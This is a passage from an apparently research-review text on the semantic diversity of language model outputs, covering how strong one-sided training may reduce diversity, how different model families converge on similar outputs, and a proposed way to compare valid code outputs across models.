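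This suggests that asking for a different answer, which worked well in *NoveltyBench*, may stop working under strong one-sided training. But Dierking and colleagues designed an extreme case and do not claim that it describes models in use, which developers train on many objectives at once. They also studied the range of human views a model can express and did not count distinct good outputs.

### Convergence between models

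Even if every model gave many distinct good outputs, the models together might offer little variety. Suppose ten models each produce valid outputs with 20 different meanings for a task. A user who tries every model can find 200 meanings if the models don't overlap, but only 20 if they all produce the same ones. Each model's effective semantic diversity score would be the same in both cases.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) point out that few methods for measuring diversity go beyond repeated sampling from a single model. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the paper's finding as high homogeneity across a wide range of model families and sizes. For example, when Wu and colleagues simply asked for book reviews, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had an average score above 0.95 for every book, and the other models they tested narrowed in similar directions.

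None of this conflicts with the results of Shypula and colleagues, who never compared one model's outputs with another's. Their method for code would make that comparison simple. Researchers could pool the valid programs that two models wrote for the same task and count the meanings that occur in both sets. Doing this for two base models and then for their tuned versions would show whether preference tuning makes different models more alike.
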